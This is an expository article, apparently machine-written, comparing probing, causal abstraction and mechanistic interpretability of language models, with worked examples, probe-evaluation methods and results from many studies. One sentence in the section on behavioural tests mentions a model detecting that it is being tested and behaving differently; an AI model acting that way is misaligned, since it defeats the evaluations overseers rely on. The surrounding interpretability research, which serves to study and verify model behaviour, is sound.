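# Probing, causal abstraction and mechanistic interpretability: three ways of explaining what a language model does

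## The three methods and the parts of a language model they examine

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives the probability that each entry in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Its developers write the training procedure, but training sets the model's billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down what those weights compute. Interpretability research tries to find this out after training. Three branches of this research examine a model's internal states. Researchers use probing to test what information they can read from those states. They use causal abstraction to test whether the states play the part of the variables in an algorithm that a person has stated. They use mechanistic interpretability to investigate which parts of the network produce a given behaviour, and how.

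Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a model, because each output follows from the model's vectors, functions and weights. A complete list of these facts is useless to a human reader, so each method offers a simplification. The hard part is to show that the simplification is faithful, meaning that it matches the computation the model performs and is not merely plausible.

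### One prompt, from tokens to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains transformers using the prompt "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D". The natural continuation is "urs", the next piece of the name.

Before the model runs, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Dursley", for example, becomes "D", "urs" and "ley". The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector per vocabulary entry, so every position in the prompt starts with its own vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that these vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in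 large ones.

The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96). Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a layer of neurons, and both add their results to the vector at each position:

$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what the attention heads add, and $f_i^{l}$ is what the neurons add. The running total, called the residual stream, does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

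Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix and adds the product to the stream at the current position. The queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and the values and fourth matrix determine what information the head copies.

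Two heads can complete "Dursley". A previous-token head in an early layer adds to the stream at "urs" the information that the previous token was "D". At the final "D", an induction head in a later layer has a query that matches keys encoding "the previous token was D", so it gives most of its weight to "urs" and raises that token's score as the next token. Elhage and colleagues discovered this arrangement in toy models without neuron layers. Induction heads appeared only in models with at least two attention layers, which makes sense because the second head depends on what the first has added.

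The neuron layers in a full-sized model work on each position separately. They multiply the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times the vector's length. They then apply a nonlinear function to each number (one common choice replaces negative numbers with zero) and project the result back to the original length. Each number in the long list is the value of one neuron. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention heads mainly route and combine information across positions, while neuron layers often transform it and retrieve stored facts.

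After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix. This gives a score for each vocabulary entry, and a function then converts the scores into probabilities. This walk-through omits the encoding of word order and a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

### Activations, directions and interventions

An activation is any intermediate number or vector that the model computes: the value of one neuron, the output of one head, the residual stream at "urs" after layer 5. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of such activations. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. For example, the activation (2, 1, −1) extends 2 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), which we find by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results: 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. Adding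 three copies of the direction to the activation raises this value to 5 and leaves the part of the activation at right angles to the direction unchanged. If the direction encoded whether a text is in French, the multiplication and sum would measure that property, and adding copies of the direction would strengthen it.

Directions matter in the residual stream because its individual entries have no special role. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that connects to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so a property may lie along any direction. In the neuron layers, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so individual neurons are a more natural place to look.

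Anyone who holds a model's weights can record all of these values and change them. Because the model runs as an ordinary computer program, a researcher can stop it after any layer, replace an activation with another, and let the remaining layers continue from there. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) lists several software libraries for doing this, including TransformerLens, pyvene and NNsight. Researchers who study weather, brains or economies have no such access to the small parts of their systems, and Geiger and colleagues argue that claims about neural networks can therefore meet an unusually strict standard of experimental testing. Outsiders who can only send prompts to a company's model also lack this access.

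Setting an internal value by hand in this way is called an intervention. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many inputs. Patching replaces an activation with the one from a run on a different input. Researchers usually measure the result by the indirect effect, which is the change in a chosen output between the normal run and the altered one. For example, if a model gives "urs" a probability of 0.9 normally but only 0.2 after a researcher zeroes the induction head's output, the head's indirect effect on that probability is 0.7. However, Mueller and colleagues warn that different components tend to appear important depending on whether the replacement is zero, random noise or an activation from another input, so an effect size means little unless the researcher says which replacement they used.

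### The linear representation hypothesis

All three methods often rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes a property as a direction in its activation space. On this view, the further an activation extends along the direction, the more strongly the property is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour to match. The weak version of the hypothesis applies to only some properties, while the strong version applies to all of them and treats an activation as approximately a weighted sum of such directions.

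The evidence supports the weak version. Linear probes succeed on many properties in many models, and researchers have changed models' behaviour in targeted ways by adding a single direction. The steering results are stronger evidence than the probing results, because a model may not use a direction that a probe can read. But even successful steering is limited evidence, since a direction that turns refusals on and off may be one of several structures through which the model encodes refusal. Barez and colleagues cite three kinds of counterexample to the strong version: features that interact nonlinearly, algorithms that depend on nonlinear transformations, and features that spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings.

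The three methods depend to different degrees on the idea that models represent properties as directions in activation space. A linear probe is designed to find such directions. Work on causal abstraction often searches for a linear subspace (the space spanned by a few directions) that matches a variable. Mechanistic studies often use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of learned directions, partly because a model may encode more features than an activation has dimensions (superposition). But a probe can also be nonlinear, and researchers can swap a whole activation vector or ablate a whole head without assuming anything about how properties are encoded within it.

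### What each method takes in and what it produces

| | Probing | Causal abstraction | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What information can a classifier recover from this activation? | Does this activation play the part of this variable in this algorithm? | Which components produce this behaviour, and how? |
| Raw material | Activations from many inputs, with a label for each | A stated algorithm, a proposed location for each variable, and pairs of inputs | A behaviour, prompts that elicit it, and the model's components and weights |
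| Product | An accuracy score | A tested degree of match between network and algorithm | A set of components and connections, with a role for each |
| Intervention on the model | None | Always | Usually |

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Each of their probes takes the activation $h$ from one layer and computes softmax($Wh + b$), a probability for every possible label. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ and leaves the model unchanged. In the Dursley case, a researcher could record the residual stream at thousands of positions in ordinary text, label each position with the token before it, and train a probe to name that token. High accuracy would show that the information can be decoded at that layer, but not that any later head uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024),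 in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might decode the word from the ripples, but that would not be evidence that the pond represents the word.

Causal abstraction starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the sum at some location, and then adds z. To test this, the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). With the same swap, the algorithm returns 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so the network should too. If the location correlated with the sum but had no effect on the output, the answer would stay at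 6. If it carried the total of all three numbers, the answer would be 15. The researcher repeats the swap over many pairs of inputs and counts how often the network and the algorithm agree.

Mechanistic interpretability need not begin with a complete algorithm. Elhage and colleagues compare it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. For the Dursley prompt, the result is a description of the pair of heads, the connection between them and what each contributes. This description can be correct and still cover only part of how the model reaches its prediction. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, note that a complete account of induction would also have to explain how the model identifies the text as a repeating pattern and how it gets from the earlier occurrence to the final prediction.

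### Three histories and one disputed word

Probing became popular around 2016 and remained so until about 2019. Alain and Bengio applied it to image classifiers, while researchers in natural language processing used it to look for syntactic categories or sentence length in the layers of language systems. The study of circuits, sets of connected components that together produce a behaviour, began in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, which also studied image models. Elhage and colleagues extended it to transformers in December 2021. Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts first applied causal abstraction to neural networks in a 2020 paper on models of entailment and negation, and Geiger and colleagues turned it into a general method in June 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the 2020 paper, along with work that year by Jesse Vig and colleagues, with the first use of patching on neural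 networks. Circuit researchers later adopted the technique.

The names of the methods do not match these divisions. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to separate the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. The term's meaning has since changed, and Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses. In the narrow technical sense, it means research that discovers causal mechanisms between input and output in a model's internal states. In the broad technical sense, it means any description of a model's internals. It can also refer to a community, largely of people who came to the subject through concern about AI risk rather than through computational linguistics. In the loosest sense, it means all of interpretability. Some researchers want a definition stricter than any of these, one that requires a complete causal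 pathway from input to output.

Whether probing and causal abstraction count as mechanistic interpretability depends on which sense of the term an author uses. Rai and colleagues use the broad technical sense, which includes plain probes. Barez and colleagues require an intervention, so they count a probe as mechanistic only when a researcher uses the direction it found to alter the model. They call causal abstraction "arguably mechanistic". Mueller and colleagues equate mechanistic interpretability with extracting causal graphs, but concede that it doesn't fully overlap with causal work, because sparse autoencoders are a standard mechanistic tool and rely on correlation.

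The 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues presents causal abstraction as the theoretical foundation of mechanistic interpretability. It describes patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering in a single formal language. This makes the methods clearer, but it does not make them equivalent, because a researcher can describe a circuit study in these terms without having tested whether the model implements a particular algorithm.

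From here on, "mechanistic interpretability" has a narrow sense: work that traces a behaviour to particular components and describes what each does. Causal abstraction differs because the researcher has to commit to an algorithm, and so to a predicted output for every swap. Both methods can use the same patching experiment, but a circuit is judged by whether it reproduces what the model ordinarily does, and a proposed algorithm by whether it predicts how the model's output changes when someone interferes with the model.

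## What a record of inputs and outputs leaves undecided

A behavioural description of a language model is a list of prompts and the outputs they produce, including how the outputs change when someone edits the prompts. From this list we know what the model did on every prompt tested, and we can rule out any algorithm that predicts a different output for one of those prompts. We still don't know what the model will do on other prompts or how it computes its outputs. More testing can tell us more about what the model does on other prompts, but even testing every possible prompt wouldn't settle how it computes its outputs, because different algorithms can give the same output for every input.

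### Prompts that nobody has tested

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts, so testers have to generalise from a tiny sample. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed how misleading a sample can be. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, which means that they trained each copy further for one task. The task was to label sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

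On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that expose shortcuts, where guessing would score 50%. One shortcut is to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words. A model that relies on it will label "The doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer visited the doctor".

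| Test | Lowest of 100 copies | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS word-overlap pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer | 93% | 98% |
| HANS word-overlap pairs where it gives the wrong answer | 5% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66.2% |
| – extra phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 4% | 76% |
| – passive sentences ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 0% | 4% |

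The MNLI score did not reveal these differences, or that none of the copies could handle the passive sentences. Yet HANS, which is also a behavioural test, separated the copies without anyone looking inside them. Its designers could write it because they had already guessed which shortcuts a model might learn, so a shortcut that nobody thought of would go untested.

Later work linked this difference in behavior to an internal one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the copies that failed on word overlap used something close to a "bag of words" strategy, which ignores word order. It also cites a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues that the successful and unsuccessful copies lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. This means that gradually changing the weights of a successful copy into those of an unsuccessful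 one would produce worse models along the way.

### Two circuits with the same outputs

The second gap remains even when someone has tested every input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to say whether two pairs of symbols show the same relation. The answer is yes if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists have used versions of this task to test abstract thought in infants and chimpanzees.

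Let each symbol be 0 or 1, and let $[x = y]$ stand for 1 if $x$ and $y$ are equal and 0 if they differ. The first circuit compares the symbols in each pair and then compares the two results:

$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \quad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \quad C = [B_1 = B_2]$

The second circuit also has a variable for the first pair, but its other inner variable computes the whole answer from the four symbols, and the output copies it:

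$D_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \quad D_2 = [[A_1 = A_2] = [A_3 = A_4]], \quad C = D_2$

The circuits give the same output on all 16 possible inputs. They come apart only when someone interferes with an inner variable. On the input (0,0,0,0), both pairs match, so all the inner variables equal 1 and both circuits output 1. Now set the first inner variable to 0 by hand:

| Input (0,0,0,0) | First circuit | Second circuit |
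|---|---|---|
| Normal inner values | $B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 1$ | $D_1 = 1$, $D_2 = 1$ |
| Normal output | 1 | 1 |
| Output after setting the first inner variable to 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first circuit, $B_1$ and $B_2$ now differ, so the output changes, while in the second the output stays the same because no later step uses $D_1$. A circuit that counts the 1s and outputs yes when their number is even also gives the same outputs on all 16 inputs, and it never compares the symbols in a pair.

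A probe would not distinguish the first two circuits either. A probe trained on the first inner variable of either circuit would recover with perfect accuracy whether the first pair matches, although only one of the circuits uses this information.

The contrast depends on which interventions we allow. Geiger and colleagues show that a researcher who may also replace the functions inside the second circuit can reproduce the effect of every change to the first. They still acknowledge a strong intuition that the second circuit does not really carry out the first one's algorithm, and they attribute it to our sense of what makes a good explanation.

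### Similar behaviour in trained networks

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in larger systems. They first compared a small recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, with a chain in which signals only move forward. After two steps, the two systems have exactly the same output probabilities for each input, so tests that set the input and read the output at that point would provide no evidence about which system produced it, however many were run. Recording one inner unit as well would give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials.

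*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about safety testing. It proposes that evaluation datasets include internal activations, because two hypotheses about a model can predict the same outputs but different internal computations.

He and his colleagues also searched language models for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer to a task. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those from a run on another prompt, and counted the set as sufficient if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. Three models from one family could name countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) needed two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed three.

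They then compared ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seed. All ten models completed sentences with the right indirect object 91–99% of the time. Two models needed only one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining model, the smallest set the search found had five heads. The mechanism could also change during training while accuracy stayed nearly the same. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, but the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

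These results are weaker than the two-circuit example in two ways. The language models have similar scores, not identical outputs, so a longer behavioural test might separate them. And a different number of heads does not prove that the algorithm is different, since two heads in one model may share a step that a single head performs in another. (Small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, do sometimes arrive at different algorithms.)

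If two models agree on every input, their internal differences matter to a user only once someone changes them, for example by training them further. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their random seed, and their final losses, which measure prediction error on the training task, were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between lines connecting cities, using examples in which the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On test questions that mixed the two groups, the models' best accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

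To find the cause, Yang and Park trained two weak models to match a strong model's activations at the fifth layer. This raised their accuracy on the mixed questions to 28% and 27%. Training them to match the strong model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%, although their top predictions agreed with the strong model's more often. This is good evidence that the activations held something useful for later learning that the ordinary outputs did not transmit. The test with cities is artificial, but copying activations also worked in Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters.

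Larger models may vary less between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The larger models diverged for a period and then became more alike again late in training, but the smaller ones never did. A test on one large model may therefore predict the behaviour of models from other seeds better than a test on one small model would. But similar output probabilities don't show that the models compute them by the same mechanism.

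### What would count as an explanation

One standard is the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, on which we explain an outcome by finding the factors that make a difference to it. Knowing them lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and gives us some control over the outcome, at least in principle. Millière and Buckner define X as a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probabilities, while every other variable stays fixed.

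By this standard, $B_1$ helps to explain the first circuit's output, but $D_1$ does not help to explain the second's. A behavioural description can also meet the standard, as long as the question is about inputs. In both circuits, changing any one of the four symbols always reverses the answer. Anyone can discover this from the inputs and outputs alone, but they would have to look inside a circuit to discover the effect of changing an inner variable.

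The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. At the computational level, we say what function it computes. At the algorithmic level, we describe the representations it uses and the steps it applies to them. At the implementational level, we describe the parts that carry out those steps. The two circuits are the same at the computational level but different at the algorithmic level. One algorithm can have many implementations. Geiger and colleagues, for instance, implement the first circuit as a small neural network with eight hidden units.

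A record of inputs and outputs is evidence about the computational level, while a full list of a model's weights and activations belongs to the implementational level. Most of the explanations people want lie between these two, at the algorithmic level, but there may not always be one to find. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, finds it compelling that language models represent linguistic properties, but accepts that this impression could be entirely misleading. If it is, we could describe the function a model computes and the arithmetic it performs, but no algorithmic explanation would be correct.

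Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

In the first circuit, $B_1$ meets all three conditions. It tracks whether the first pair matches, and the output depends on it. Setting it to 0 when the symbols match makes the circuit treat them as different and give the wrong answer. $D_1$ carries the same information but fails the second condition, because the output does not depend on it.

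The third condition is needed to explain errors. Suppose a model labels "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some internal state can represent a word as a verb when it isn't one.

Philosophers disagree about whether this condition belongs on the list. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts all three conditions, whereas *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and so should not be part of the test. Harding presents the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition. The dispute matters less when choosing between behavioural and internal evidence, because the second condition already requires knowing what the system does with its internal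 states.

### What behavioural tests do well

Editing a prompt is an intervention on the model's input, so it can establish cause and effect. Harding gives an invented example in which GPT-3 reads "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and answers that the patient was unwell. When "he" replaces "she", the answer changes to the doctor. Only the pronoun was edited, so it caused the different answer. This would be enough to reveal a biased pattern of answers and predict it in similar sentences, but not to show whether the model represents the doctor as male, since a direct association between "she" and "patient" could produce the same answers.

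Editing prompts can also show that a high score is misleading. Millière and Buckner describe a 2023 study in which GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories about characters with false beliefs. When another researcher made small changes to the stories that still required reasoning about beliefs, performance fell sharply. This showed, without any inspection of activations, that the original score was poor evidence of a general ability.

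Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue for much more testing of this kind on AI agents, which take actions over many steps. They want researchers to vary an agent's surroundings and study its sequence of actions as well as its final score. In a precedent they cite from robotics, simple oscillators that ignored all sensor readings were competitive with learned walking controllers on the usual benchmarks. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse, but the oscillators kept working. Cherep and colleagues see such tests as a complement to interpretability.

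Many practical predictions don't require knowing the mechanism. If test examples are a random sample of the inputs a model will receive in use, we can estimate how well it will perform with ordinary statistics. The MNLI test has 9,815 examples, enough to estimate a copy's accuracy on similar sentence pairs to within about 0.7 percentage points, whatever algorithm that copy uses. The estimate is no longer justified when the inputs are of a different kind, as they were with HANS, or when a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

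Behavioural tests also take little effort. Someone only has to run the model and check its answers, which outsiders can do without access to its weights. To show that a small set of heads was sufficient, He and colleagues ran between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim, after a search and pilot that used 8 million in total. They ran another 100,000 to 300,000 per model to show that no pair of heads was sufficient. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend behavioural tests for quick checks during development and for deciding which behaviours deserve a slower investigation of the model's internals.

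## How a probe is trained and what its accuracy measures

Probing is the simplest of the three methods, because a researcher needs only recorded activations and a label for each.

### From labelled words to a curve across layers

To find out whether a model's activations carry each word's part of speech, we need a text in which every word is already labeled. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that linguists annotated with 45 part-of-speech tags. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent layers instead of attention heads, on nearly 40,000 of these sentences and recorded the activation at each word in one layer.

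A linear probe computes softmax($Wh + b$), where the matrix $W$ has one row for each of the 45 tags. Multiplying a row by the activation $h$ measures how far $h$ extends along one direction, and adding the matching entry of $b$ gives the score for that tag. Training raises the probability that the probe assigns to the correct tags. The researcher tests the probe on sentences left out of training and counts the words it labels correctly.

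Repeating this for every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) reports accuracies of 93.7% on ELMo's initial word vectors, 97.5% at the first recurrent layer and 97.3% at the second. The initial vectors depend only on the word itself, so they are the same for "love" the noun and "love" the verb. Researchers usually interpret such a curve to mean that the first layer adds information from the surrounding words and the second mostly keeps it.

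It is less clear what a good score means. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers have taken a good score as evidence of a representation's quality, or of how readable or extractable the information is, often without defining these terms. A score also needs a baseline, such as the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, or of a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. The accuracy of this second probe can be surprisingly high, even though the copy has learned nothing.

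### When the probe learns the task itself

The main difficulty is that the probe also learns from labelled data, so it may learn to do the task without relying on any grammatical information encoded by the model. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to match the vector for "walk" with the tag "verb", which only requires recognising the word, whatever its role in the sentence.

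Hewitt and Liang used a control task to measure how well a probe can memorise. They gave each distinct word a random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb every time it occurred. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising them word by word. Its highest expected accuracy is the share of test words that also appeared in training, plus some correct guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

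| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is much better at memorising. Its 0.1-point advantage over the linear probe is therefore poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly. Dropout, the most popular way to restrict a probe, did not reliably make these larger probes more selective.

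Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which would help a probe that memorises.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to the control task in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They point out that "love" always has the same tag in the control task, whereas its real tag depends on the sentence. The ideal solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table, so the control task differs from the real one in more than having random labels.

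*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. Its method, which prompts the language model itself for the tag, scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective method in the paper, but a different test in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper's explanation is that activations may also contain information that helps with random tags. Since each random tag depends only on the word, activations that identify words clearly would make the control task easier for any probe.

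### Counting the effort a probe needs

Voita and Titov measure how much effort it takes to predict the labels as well as how accurate the predictions are. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives probability $p(y_i \mid h_i)$ to the correct label for word $i$, the labels cost

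$L = -\sum_i \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$

bits. A label costs one bit if the probe gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.014 bits if the probability was 0.99.

Bob also has to obtain the probe, and Voita and Titov account for this in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights, and weights that need less precision take fewer bits. In the online code, she sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. Alice and Bob then train the same probe on those labels, use it to transmit the next batch, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples, most of the batches take few bits.

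At ELMo's first layer, the variational code needed 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. Sending the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. The accuracies on the two tasks were much closer, at 97.5% and 91.9%. Description length was also stable across ten probe settings, whereas accuracy was not. However, these results don't establish which layer is better, because the real tags took more bits at the second layer (103 kilobits) but selectivity was higher there.

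### Why "how much is encoded" needs a limit on the probe

Pimentel and colleagues treat probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activations reduces our uncertainty about the label. Let $S$ be the sentence, $H$ the activations and $T$ the label. The model computes $H$ from $S$ alone, and no computation can add information about $T$ that the sentence lacked, so $I(T;H) \le I(T;S)$. If every sentence produces different activations, then in principle we can recover the sentence from them, so $I(T;S) \le I(T;H)$ and the two quantities are equal.

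An unrestricted probe with unlimited data would find exactly as much information in the activations as in the sentence itself. The same holds for every layer that keeps sentences distinct, and even for a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang similarly observed that a powerful enough probe can learn any task from a representation that loses no information.

An encrypted letter contains all the information in the original, but only for someone who can break the code. If we want to say that the original is more informative, we have to specify what the reader can do. Yilun Xu and colleagues formalised this idea in 2020 as usable information. For a chosen family $V$ of readers, such as all linear probes, it is

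$I_V(h \to y) = L_V(y) - L_V(y \mid h)$

where $L_V(y)$ is the lowest average cost in bits per label that any reader in $V$ can achieve without the activations, and $L_V(y \mid h)$ is the lowest with them. Unlike mutual information, this quantity can increase from one layer to the next, because a layer can make information easier for the chosen readers to extract.

Researchers disagree about which probe to use. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most powerful probe available to estimate the information in a representation. For comparisons, they propose control functions, which alter the representation and measure how much information about the label is lost. Belinkov reports that later work by Zining Zhu and Frank Rudzicz found this method almost equivalent to control tasks, in theory and in experiments. Voita and Titov hold that a good representation should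 also allow a simple probe to predict the labels. In another 2020 paper, Pimentel and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy for probes of many levels of complexity.

Researchers have not settled on one kind of probe because different probes measure different things. A linear probe measures what information is available along fixed directions in the activations, and may miss a property that the model encodes nonlinearly. A very powerful probe measures what can be computed from the activations, including properties the model never computes. To explain behaviour, we need to know what the model's later layers can extract, and no standard probe is built to match them. This is one reason why researchers also erase information from activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Causal abstraction has the same problem when the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex.

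### Misleading labels, small samples and unfamiliar inputs

Even a simple probe can learn the wrong property if that property tends to accompany the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a given activation from the step-by-step reasoning of LLaMA 3.1 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by recognising an activation's position.

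As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained new probes on the shuffled labels. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA and 0.263 in Qwen, and the difference was positive for all 50 probes in the main analysis. The real probes must therefore have used information besides position, though this control cannot rule out other confounds.

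The amount of data matters too. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *On the data requirements of probing* that common probing datasets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. They recommend running a small pilot to compare two probes or two layers, then using a formula from learning theory to calculate how much data would limit the error to half the observed difference. If the pilot shows almost no difference, there may be none to find, even with more data.

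In Zhu and colleagues' worked example, a linear probe on 4,096-dimensional activations needs 40,000 examples to come within 0.05 of the best possible accuracy. But the calculation counts the possible probes by multiplying the number of values a weight can take by the number of weights. It should raise the first number to the power of the second, and the same formula would then give about 73 million examples. The procedure has better support from their case studies, where the recommended sample sizes always gave more than an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

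A probe that works on held-out examples of the same kind may still fail in a new context. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, analyse a probe that learns to separate squares from circles using only red shapes and then has to classify blue ones. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine similarity between the square–circle direction among red shapes and the one among blue shapes. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The error rate on blue shapes is approximately

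$\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$

where $d$ is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, $\sigma$ is the spread of the blue activations along the probe's direction, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $d$ is four times $\sigma$, the error is about 2% when $\alpha$ is 1, 16% when it is 0.5, and 50% when it is 0. The formula assumes that someone has moved the probe's cut-off to the midpoint of the blue examples, so a probe that keeps its old cut-off may do worse.

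Yang and colleagues also found that the nonlinear function applied to neurons makes these directions less consistent across contexts. Removing its effect helped linear probes generalise in the language model Gemma 4 and the image model DINOv3.

### Decoders that answer in words

An ordinary probe can only choose among labels that a researcher has supplied. Some newer tools use a second language model to describe activations in free text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of the model under study to answer questions about its activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds a recorded activation $v$ to the residual stream $h$ at each placeholder, scaled to the same length as $h$:

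$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answers questions about the instructions a model received at the start of a conversation. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations. This prediction task requires no labels and works with any text.

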